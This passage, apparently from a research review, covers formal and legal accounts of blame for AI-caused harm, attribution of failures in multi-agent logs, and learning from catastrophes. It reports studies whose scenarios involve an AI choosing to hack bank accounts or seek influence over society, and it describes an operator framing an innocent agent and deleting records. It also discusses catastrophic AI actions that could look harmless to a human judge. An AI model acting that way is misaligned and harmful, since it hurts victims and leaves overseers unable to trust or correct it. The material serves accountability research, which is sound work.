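Chockler and Halpern turn this idea into a calculation. List the situations the agent thought possible before it acted, find the degree of responsibility its action would have in each, and take the average, weighted by probability:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

For each of the ten marksmen in the firing squad with one loaded rifle, this gives a blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. But if something about a marksman's rifle makes him 70% sure that it is the loaded one, his blame is 0.7, even if he fired a blank. If he is wrongly certain that someone else has the loaded rifle, his blame is 0, even though he killed the prisoner.

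Suppose B is about to open its valve at 9:00 on day 30. It knows the plant is running, but it hasn't read the log and thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody has raised the pressure limit. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that C will open the other valve.

| Situation | Probability | B's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is unchanged | 0.6 | 0 |
| The limit is raised and C keeps its valve shut | 0.2 | 1 |
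| The limit is raised and C opens its valve | 0.2 | 1/2 |

B's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.3. If it had read the log, it would have known about the raised limit, and its blame would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The investigator therefore has to decide whether B should have read the log. If she uses only what B believed, an agent can keep its blame low by not checking the relevant information.

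She also has to ignore what people learned afterwards. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anybody falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will give the neighbour a cold he would otherwise have avoided. Once he has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3, or one third. If a cold costs $300, these chances correspond to $30 and $100. The one-third figure is the probability of causation, which suits a claim for compensation. But the neighbour's illness doesn't make Joe's action any worse, so the 10% figure seems the fairer measure of his blame.

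### Could the agent have done better?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action with the alternatives the agent had. An action is blameworthy to the extent that it made the harm more likely than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was costly:

blameworthiness = (P(harm | action) − P(harm | alternative)) × (N − extra cost) / N

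Any negative difference counts as 0, and the agent's blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. N has to be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives the costs less weight.

If B has read the log, opening its valve raises the probability of a burst from 0.5 to 1, so its blameworthiness is 0.5 before costs are counted. Suppose keeping the valve shut would lose $20,000 of production. With N at $100,000, B's blameworthiness falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With N at $1 million, it is 0.49. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective and should depend on the situation. They include costs because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing.

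The probabilities used to judge blame can differ from the agent's own. A driver who has had several beers may honestly believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not let him rely on that belief.

They define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if its action could not affect that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance, and Sibella is eating there too. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't hurt Sibella, so he intended to kill only Rufus. By this test, A did not intend the burst if it raised the limit to increase output and would have done so even if this couldn't cause a burst. A saboteur would have had no reason to raise the limit in that case. This test is hard to apply to an AI system because the investigator has to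 know what the system was trying to achieve.

### When everyone expects the harm anyway

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome:

- **Control:** The agent had control over its action. Beckers assumes that an AI system meets this condition whenever its program is operating correctly.
- **Causation:** The action caused the outcome, according to his Counterfactual NESS definition.
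- **Knowledge:** The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. An alternative that left the outcome equally likely also counts, if it would have made the agent less likely to cause it.

The last part of Beckers's knowledge condition leads to a disagreement with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Suppose all ten rifles in the firing squad are loaded, and each marksman is certain that the others will shoot. The prisoner will die whatever any one of them does, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives each a blameworthiness of 1 − 1 = 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. Under his conditions all ten are responsible, because each could have avoided being one of the killers without making the death more likely.

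The table applies the three accounts to B when it opens its valve. In the last row, B knows about the raised limit and is certain that C will open its valve too.

| What B believes | Degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | Blameworthiness before costs (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Responsible (Beckers)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit may be raised (40%), and C may open its valve (50%) | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | Yes |
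| The limit is raised, and C may open its valve (50%) | 0.75 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| The limit is raised, and C will open its valve | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the problem themselves. If every fisherman in a fishery expects the others to overfish, each has little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks, although the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. They call this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide the group's blame among its members.

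Beckers's answer seems better for the tank, because otherwise B and C could each use the other as an excuse. It also matters that he treats the probability of causing the harm as secondary. Under an earlier definition by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, responsibility depended only on whether the agent could have made itself less likely to be a cause. Beckers's counterexample is a bomb wired to two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. The assassin turns on the second, which makes an explosion certain. Because of the wiring, this *reduces* the probability that his choice causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. Braham and van Hees's definition would therefore not hold him responsible, although he knowingly made the explosion certain.

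Beckers also proposes his own measure of the degree of responsibility. It adds the increase in the probability of the harm to α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight he leaves open. Each marksman in the fully loaded squad scores 0 + α, while a lone gunman scores 1 + α. The measure therefore assigns some responsibility to people who join in a harm they couldn't prevent, but less than to someone who causes it alone.

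His conditions leave out how much of a burden the alternative would have been. He treats responsibility as a prerequisite for blame, and leaves that burden and the badness of the outcome to a later definition.

### How negligence law compares

American courts ask related questions when someone sues for carelessness. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that negligence generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a sufficient legal connection to the injury, and damages.

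Breach serves much the same purpose as the formal conditions on knowledge and cost. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen and done, so B could not avoid a finding of breach by leaving the log unread if reasonable care required reading it. Causation is a separate requirement, as it is for Beckers, so in the 9:04 version of the tank case the neighbour would lose a claim against C's operator however careless the operator had been.

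None of the three formal accounts includes people's duties. Suppose an engineer at another company happened to see the new pressure limit and could have prevented the burst with a free phone call. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, her silence could be highly blameworthy, but courts would normally find she had no duty to call. An investigator who uses one of these formulas should therefore work out each party's duties first. Otherwise, the investigator may blame whoever happened to be well informed.

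### Blaming an AI system or the people behind it

B itself can't be a defendant in a negligence case, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't pay damages. A court has to trace its conduct to a company or a human being. Whether B can be morally blamed is less settled. Beckers's conditions require only minimal agency, and B can meet them. But people usually blame someone to demand an explanation, an apology or a change of behaviour, or to justify punishment. It is doubtful that punishing B would achieve anything that retraining it would not.

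If B can't be blamed, perhaps nobody can. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the makers and operators of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict its behaviour, so they can't fairly be held responsible for it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who believe in such a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree, in that the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

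The argument is weakest where it infers that developers are blameless because their model's behaviour is unpredictable. A developer may be unable to predict which runs will go wrong and still know that about 1% of them will. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, that developer deserves some blame, because releasing the model raises the probability of harm and the developer could have waited. So does anyone who connects 100 copies of the model to one tank, since the combined risk is easy to calculate in advance. Some critics add that a machine has no right to act on its own, so a user who lets it act on his behalf accepts responsibility before it starts.

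These replies don't cover a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. In that case there may be nobody to blame, just as nobody is to blame when the steering fails on a well-maintained car. The victim can still receive compensation if the law imposes liability without fault, as the EU's new product rules do. Philosophers have begun to distinguish this gap in blame from other gaps, such as when nobody can explain what a system did or nobody takes on the duty to prevent the next accident. An investigator can do something about those other gaps even when no one deserves blame.

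Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite mistake of blaming a human who had little control over what an automated system did. A summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

The supervisor in the tank case might be an example. If the alarm went off falsely 50 times a day, the supervisor could not have halted the plant each time, and most of the blame should go to whoever designed or approved the alarm. But if it sounded once a year and the supervisor had a working halt button, the supervisor had plenty of control. Elish's idea is a reason to check how much control the nearest human had, rather than assume they had little.

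### What makes people hold someone responsible

Experiments suggest which mistakes people are likely to make. Lagnado and colleagues propose that people consider how *pivotal* a contributor was, meaning how close the person came to changing the outcome, as in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. They also propose that people consider how *critical* the person seemed beforehand, when nobody knew how the others would perform.

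They tested this with 40 people, who rated contestants in a game where each player had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some teams won only if every member succeeded, while others needed just one success. Participants rated a player as highly critical if the team couldn't win without him, and less critical if a teammate's success could replace his.

Surprisingly, participants held a player *more* responsible in a team where everyone had to succeed than in one where a single success was enough, apparently because he had seemed more important from the start. Degrees of responsibility give the opposite order. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each player could have won the game alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, three other results would have to change before any player became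 decisive, so each has a degree of 1/4. Players who could have changed the result did still receive higher ratings when the structure of the team stayed the same.

Safety systems are often like the team that needs only one success. If a plant has four independent safeguards and all of them fail, each failure was decisive, because any one safeguard would have prevented the accident. People may still excuse each failure because the other three safeguards also failed. They might likewise blame the tank's supervisor less because B and C could also have prevented the burst.

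### How people judge humans and AI systems

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado reported five experiments on judgments about AI in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026). British and American participants read about a theft from bank accounts and rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability.

In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. The AI's rating was 74 when the user set the goal and the AI chose only the method, and almost the same, 73, when the AI also chose its own goal, seeking money to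 gain influence over society.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out. Together with the second, it allows a comparison of the same conduct by a human and by an AI:

| Conduct | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
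| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked to make money and chose to hack accounts | 94 | 74 |

Humans received 20 to 40 more points of blame than AI systems for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. That would be a fair reason to blame an AI less for following orders, but it doesn't obviously explain the last row, where the AI chose the crime itself.

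The fourth experiment also included a developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run them. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't accept a responsibility gap, since participants held a distant company responsible for what an autonomous system did.

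The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, this description lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same under both descriptions.

All five experiments used variations on one story, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues note that in earlier work on automated cars, people blamed the machine less than the human in one study and more in another.

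### Where blame goes when the AI can't take it

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of 199 American mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to a harm, such as a faked kidnapping or a deletion of business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

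Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so more often in stories where the deployer had contributed to the harm, so some may have been using the AI as a stand-in for the company.

Three participants started with identical percentages for a story about a leaked manuscript, but redistributed the AI's 15% quite differently:

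| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's damages fell in proportion to his fault, he would receive $15,000 less under the last of these verdicts than under the first.

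How often blame moved to the wrong party depends on where it should have gone. If the deployer should take all of the AI's share, as an employer does for an employee, some of it wrongly went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If the other parties' shares should instead grow in proportion, the victim or the user received too much blame in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of bias because the higher one counts people who merely rescaled their original percentages. In about a quarter of these judgments, then, people considered the victim or the user relatively more at fault just because they could no longer blame the AI.

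### Labelling incidents

Overseers who label which party or action was at fault in an incident make the same kinds of judgment. Trained investigators may do better than these participants, but assuming so would be unwise.

A useful precaution is to record the grounds for blame before choosing a label: whether the action contributed to the harm, what the agent knew or should have known at the time, what duty it had, and what it would have given up by choosing a safer alternative. The labeller can then ask whether the label would change if the human and the AI had swapped places. Sometimes it should, because a supervisor may have had a duty or information that the AI lacked, but the labeller should be able to name that difference. Fixing the list of parties in advance would prevent the user from seeming less blameworthy just because the software is described in more detail. If the labelling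 scheme doesn't allow labellers to assign fault to the AI, it should specify who is assigned the AI's share, so that labellers don't give it to the nearest person by default.

Rankings of fault are probably more trustworthy than percentages. Nguyen and colleagues predicted the order of the parties' fault from each participant's answers about who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who was able to prevent it. Among parties judged to have caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of these grounds for fault received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical grounds, their shares of fault were within 10 percentage points only 37% of the time.

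A labeller's written explanation may not reveal that the consequences of a label influenced it. In the last part of the study, one participant learned that a victim with 50% or more of the fault would receive nothing, then cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. Few participants crossed such a threshold, and none of those who did and gave reasons mentioned the money. To check for this influence, overseers could have a second person label the same incident without knowing the consequences.

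## How accurately AI agents' failures are attributed from their records

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the first benchmark for attributing failures in teams of AI agents, or nearly half an hour per run. An overseer whose agents fail thousands of times a month can't label every failure by hand, so researchers have tried giving the logs to language models and asking which agent and step went wrong.

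### The Who&When benchmark

To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran teams of agents on real-world questions from two collections, GAIA and AssistantBench, and kept the logs of the runs that failed. Of the 184 logs, 126 came from teams that a program had put together, each for a single question. These logs average about nine steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers had designed by hand, and average about 52 steps.

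Each expert labelled a third of the logs with the agent most responsible for the failure, the step containing the earliest decisive error and why it was an error. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until all three agreed, instead of taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model to find the mistake in a log: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The score for steps is no better than chance, since random guessing finds the right step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the long ones, according to Liao and colleagues, or about 14% across all the logs.

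### What raised the scores

Scores on Who&When have risen a lot since then. The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified the step the experts chose.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown the whole log at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, small trained model | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| *DCFA*, average over six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
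| Best of five newer commercial models, prompted directly | 52.4% | 39.3% |

Liao and colleagues more than tripled GPT-4o's score on the short logs by making it work through each log in stages. The model first finds the step where the failure became visible and identifies which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It then follows that information forwards, marking where a mistake enters, spreads or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. When Liao and colleagues left out the search for spreading mistakes, the scores fell to 13.5% and 1.7%.

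*DCFA* also builds a graph of which steps depend on which. Its best result on the short logs is slightly higher, at 53.2%, but it uses the correct answer to the question and takes about 300 seconds per log instead of 15.

The last row of the table comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short logs and Opus 4.8 on the long ones, so newer models do about as well without a graph as GPT-4o does with one. The scores are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs. With sets that small, a single long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points, so the order of the top methods could easily change.

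Training a small model on labelled failures takes less computation. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs about 0.6 seconds for a short log. When tuned to produce a shortlist, the model included the labelled step in its top three candidates for 65% of short logs and 35% of long ones. It is designed to favour early steps, which suits a benchmark whose experts always chose the earliest decisive error, but that preference isn't evidence that an early step caused a particular failure.

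More complete records also make attribution more accurate. Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and a working copy of each system. Given the complete records, the best method that only read them identified the right step 30.3% of the time, compared with about 17% when given only the agents' outputs. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps raised the score to 33.3%. The gain may be small because the only steps tested are those already flagged from reading the log.

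*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) named the exact step at fault in 90.9% of 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose makers inserted the faults on purpose. This is weak evidence that the method works on natural failures, because the method was probably recognising traces of how the faults were made. It compares patterns of words and characters, and it still found 86.8% of the inserted faults after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. On systems it had not seen in training, it found 49.0% of the inserted faults, about the same as the 49.4% that always picking the last step would have found. On failures that arose naturally, it scored 27.1% on TraceElephant and 37.5% on a set drawn from Who&When.

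At the end of 2026, an investigator who gives an agent's log to a good model can expect it to identify the step that caused the failure about half the time for a short run and about a third of the time for a long one. This is accurate enough to help the investigator decide where to look first, but too unreliable a basis for deciding what to forbid.

### What models encode but don't report

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the information or because they don't use it. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activations for every step in a log, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the failing step from those activations.

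The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the short logs, the largest model named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, while a probe reading its activations found it 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

Zheng and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved, the model components that each move information from some parts of the text to others. Some heads, which they call locators, concentrate on the failing step just before the model answers. Others, called writers, have the most influence on which step number the model outputs. The researchers let up to five locators vote on a step and pushed the writers towards the winning step. This "grafting" raised the largest model's score on the short logs to 30.2%, and for all seven models it identified the failing step more accurately than any prompt did.

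The gap is real, but "knows" may be too strong. A probe learns from the experts' labels, so it can pick up anything that tends to accompany a labelled step, such as the wording of early plans, even if the model never treats that as a sign of error. Grafting is better evidence because it uses the model's own attention, although the labels still determine which heads count as locators. Nobody has shown that this gap exists in the large commercial models that now score around 50%.

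### Is one earliest error the right target?

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label may be wrong or only one of several reasonable answers. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of a good run. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

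In and colleagues conclude that models only seemed bad at attribution because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers matched the range of the experts' views well. Their criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, but it probably doesn't explain all the errors. Before any discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed fairly well on the responsible step (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet the best method missed the agreed step two times out of three.

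Some labels come mostly from models. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to label 1,496 failures. All three chose the same step in 766 cases and two agreed in 346, while the remaining 384 went to manual review. A high score against such labels partly reflects agreement between models, which may share the same mistakes.

The single label causes the most trouble when several actions are jointly responsible. In the tank case, a full answer is that A and the supervisor could each have prevented the burst alone, and that B and C could have prevented it only together. A benchmark built on the Who&When rule accepts only A, so a correct account of the two valves would score zero.

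DCFA attributes a joint error to the step whose correction would bring the outcome closest to the right answer. In one of its examples, agents are asked for a missing character in a computer program. One agent retrieves incomplete definitions at step 8, another passes them on unchecked at step 9, and a third invents a solution from them at step 12. DCFA labels step 12 as the error, but a developer who fixed only that step would leave a system that still retrieves incomplete definitions and doesn't check them. DCFA warns against using its results as an automated mechanism for accountability.

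Omissions are also easy to miss. According to *AUDITA*, in 58.7% of Who&When runs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent during the decisive error and was not labeled as responsible. Not all of these agents could have caught the mistake, but an attribution method gets no credit on the benchmark for identifying those that could.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita takes a different approach. It requires records designed to serve as evidence, and it gives every party a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. In the tank case, it would work like this:

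1. Each agent signs every message with a private cryptographic key. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect its author expects, such as an open feed valve. Recipients acknowledge delivery. At regular intervals a recorder publishes a digital fingerprint of the messages, so nobody can later change or delete one without leaving a sign.
2. After the burst, the operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state, such as the tank no longer holding pressure. The program follows the citations back from the harm and collects the messages that led to it. It adds required messages that nobody sent, including the supervisor's halt.
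3. It checks whether each command's effect actually arrived. If the tank had burst at 9:04, this check would remove C's command.
4. It applies Halpern's modified definition of causation to the remaining candidates. A and the supervisor each get 1, and B and C each get 1/2.
5. It replays the incident with each proposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. For the valves, it has to remove both commands together.

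The replay in step 5 protects against mistakes in the causal model. If engineers had wrongly assumed that either flow was enough to burst the tank, the model would call B and C duplicates, but a replay without B's command would show the tank surviving. When the software gives the same output every time, one replay settles the matter. Otherwise the investigator has to compare many replays with and without the cause. If she runs *n* of each and accepts a probability α of reporting a cause whose true effect is below the margin δ, the observed risk must fall by at least

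δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2*n*))

With δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and 100 replays of each version, the risk has to fall by about 40 percentage points for Audita to confirm a cause. With 1,000 replays of each, a fall of 19 points is enough. Confirming a weak cause therefore takes many replays, and Audita is more likely to miss one than to report a false one.

### How well it works

CulpaBench, from the same paper, tests attribution on simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. The accidents follow patterns found in 42 public records of real accidents, including duplicate causes, preemption and omissions. Error is the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. Audita's average error was 0, compared with 0.30 for the best language-model judges and 0.43 for a method that removes one action at a time.

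The judges did worst when nobody was at fault. In 300 such accidents, Audita named no one, while the judges named somebody in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required halt. The judges named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the party that should have issued the halt as a candidate. A judge that read only the valve commands in the tank case might overlook the supervisor in the same way.

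Audita's perfect score mainly shows that the program calculates what it is meant to, because the benchmark's true answers come from exact replays of a simulation and from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by 2026 standards. In a more realistic test, where language models made their own mistakes on maths problems, Audita's error was 0.17, against 0.59 for a judge and 0.22 for the Shapley value. Audita's advantage depends on the records and the replays. On Who&When, whose runs can't be replayed, a stripped-down version named the right step 32.1% of the time, about the same as the judges.

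Computing time also limits the method, since it roughly doubles with each additional candidate. Fourteen candidates took 62 seconds, so 24 would take about 18 hours. The method can't handle an incident with hundreds of interacting agents unless the investigator can group them. It also doesn't apply to harms that build up gradually, without a moment at which they occur.

### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, one of which is that investigators can rerun the components exactly. This requires fixed model versions and recorded random seeds. Many companies rent their models from a provider that may change them, in which case investigators can run only the statistical version of the replay.

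Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The tank case could easily violate this assumption. If B's flow raises the pressure and C reacts to its own pressure gauge, B has influenced C without sending it a message. When the experimenters moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, the audit left some of the responsibility unattributed (0.157 on their scale) but did not shift it to other agents.

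The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key, but the key holders themselves may be dishonest. Suppose B's operator programs B to open its valve only after C sends a routine status report, and to cite that report. C's harmless report then becomes a but-for cause of B's action. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the innocent party's degree of causal responsibility rose to 1 every time. Audita never found the innocent party culpable, though, because culpability also requires a breach of duty in the party's own signed conduct. This is a strong reason to keep causation and breach separate in a verdict, and to write down the duties beforehand. In the experiments, changing only the standard of duty changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of incidents.

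### When records are missing

If a record is missing, Audita calculates each party's degree of responsibility under every possibility that fits the surviving evidence, and reports the lowest and highest values. For example, if someone deletes C's command to open its valve and the flow readings are also lost, the published fingerprint shows that a message from C is missing, but not whether it was the command.

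| | If C sent the command | If C did not | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |

C's operator gains little by deleting the message, because C's upper value stays at 1/2 and the report shows whose message is missing. B's upper value rises but its lower value doesn't, so someone who gives the accused the benefit of the doubt would treat B as before. In 450 tests with deleted records, the interval always contained the true value.

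These intervals show which values the evidence can't rule out, and they aren't confidence intervals. A range of 1/2 to 1 doesn't mean that 3/4 is the most likely value. The intervals also work only if the investigator knows that something is missing. A message deleted before the recorder publishes its next fingerprint may leave no gap, so the fingerprints should be frequent and somebody other than the operator should keep a copy.

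### What to log, and when to return no verdict

An investigator can't recover most of this evidence afterwards, so the plant's operators have to decide in advance what to keep. For each action, the log should contain everything the agent received, what it produced, its tool calls and their results, and the model's version and settings. It should also record which earlier messages the action responded to, what effect the agent expected and what the sensors then measured. Saved copies of the system's state let an investigator restart a run partway through. The log should also include a list of duties, because without one an investigator can't tell from the log that the supervisor should have halted the plant and didn't.

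The storage required is a weak reason not to do this. In Audita's simulations, a signed message took 393 bytes and the record of a complete incident took 118 kilobytes, although full prompts and sensor data would need more. How long the log is kept matters more for delayed harms. If the plant deleted its logs after two weeks, the record of A's change would be gone by the time the tank burst. It would be safer to keep the record of a changed setting for as long as the setting is in force, plus the time its effects might take to appear.

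Even with good records, the investigator should sometimes return no verdict. She should withhold one if she replays the incident unchanged and can't reproduce the harm at anything like the expected rate, since the replay is probably missing something that mattered. She should also withhold one if removing the suspected action makes no difference larger than chance, even when she removes it together with any actions that might duplicate its effect. If her only evidence is a model's reading of the log, the suspected action still needs to be tested. If experts disagree because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done, reporting each attribution with its reasons is more honest than picking one.

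"No verdict" means that the evidence is too weak, so it should also be kept distinct from "nobody was responsible", which is a finding that needs evidence of its own.

Missing evidence about one party need not delay everything else. Without C's message, the investigator can't tell whether C helped burst the tank, and shouldn't charge C's operator on that basis. But A's degree of responsibility is 1 whatever the message contained, so the plant can change its rule on pressure limits now.

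## Turning an attribution into a constraint that a system learns

Engineers can rewrite the plant's rule on pressure limits by hand. A system that learns from its own runs has to work out such a rule, often from only a label for a whole run, such as "the tank burst". To turn that label into a constraint, its learning method must select which states or actions to penalise, and few methods test whether those states or actions caused the outcome.

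### Judging whole runs

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a general model of learning with catastrophes, meaning events so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a human reviewer, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The transcripts can be imagined as well as real, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting in the world, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

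If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, the developers could search for a situation in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent, and repeat until they found no more such situations. Searching every situation would take far too long, so Christiano suggested training a second AI system to look for the dangerous ones. The reward of −1 applies to the whole transcript, so the agent has to compare many transcripts to learn which of its actions to avoid.

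Christiano assumed that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this can't be true if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes. For any outcome the oracle calls catastrophic, some possible environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. No policy would be safe, because an earthquake could burst the tank even after everyone at the plant had behaved faultlessly for a month.

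Christiano's oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in circumstances it could be expected to handle. This focus on decisions answers the objection, but the oracle must then attribute the harm before the agent can learn from it. Shah suspected that the oracle would end up checking whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad. In the tank case, a reviewer would have to recognise A's change as a terrible decision even though nothing went wrong for 29 days. Christiano also warned that a powerful system's catastrophic actions might look inoffensive to a human judge, and proposed that people and AI systems judge together.

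### Marking the steps just before a catastrophe

Intrinsic fear, a method from 2016, only requires someone to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The method then treats whatever came shortly before the catastrophe as dangerous.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, intrinsic fear, for deep Q-network agents that keep repeating catastrophes because they forget them. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the agent's recent experience, and further training overwrites what it learned. Large penalties don't solve the problem, because the network forgets those too.

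Intrinsic fear adds a separate "fear model", which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. It works like this:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the states within the fear radius on a danger list and the earlier states of that run on a safe list.
2. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from the two lists, and it never deletes the dangerous ones.
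3. When it updates the Q-network, it subtracts a penalty from the value that the network is learning to predict:

target = reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state)

Here F is the fear model's probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on a toy game in which a player earns more the higher she stands on a hill, but dies if she walks off the edge. The ordinary network learned to play well but later began always walking uphill. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On three Atari games, intrinsic fear raised the agents' scores. It also reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but not in *Seaquest*, where the agents may have traded lives for points.

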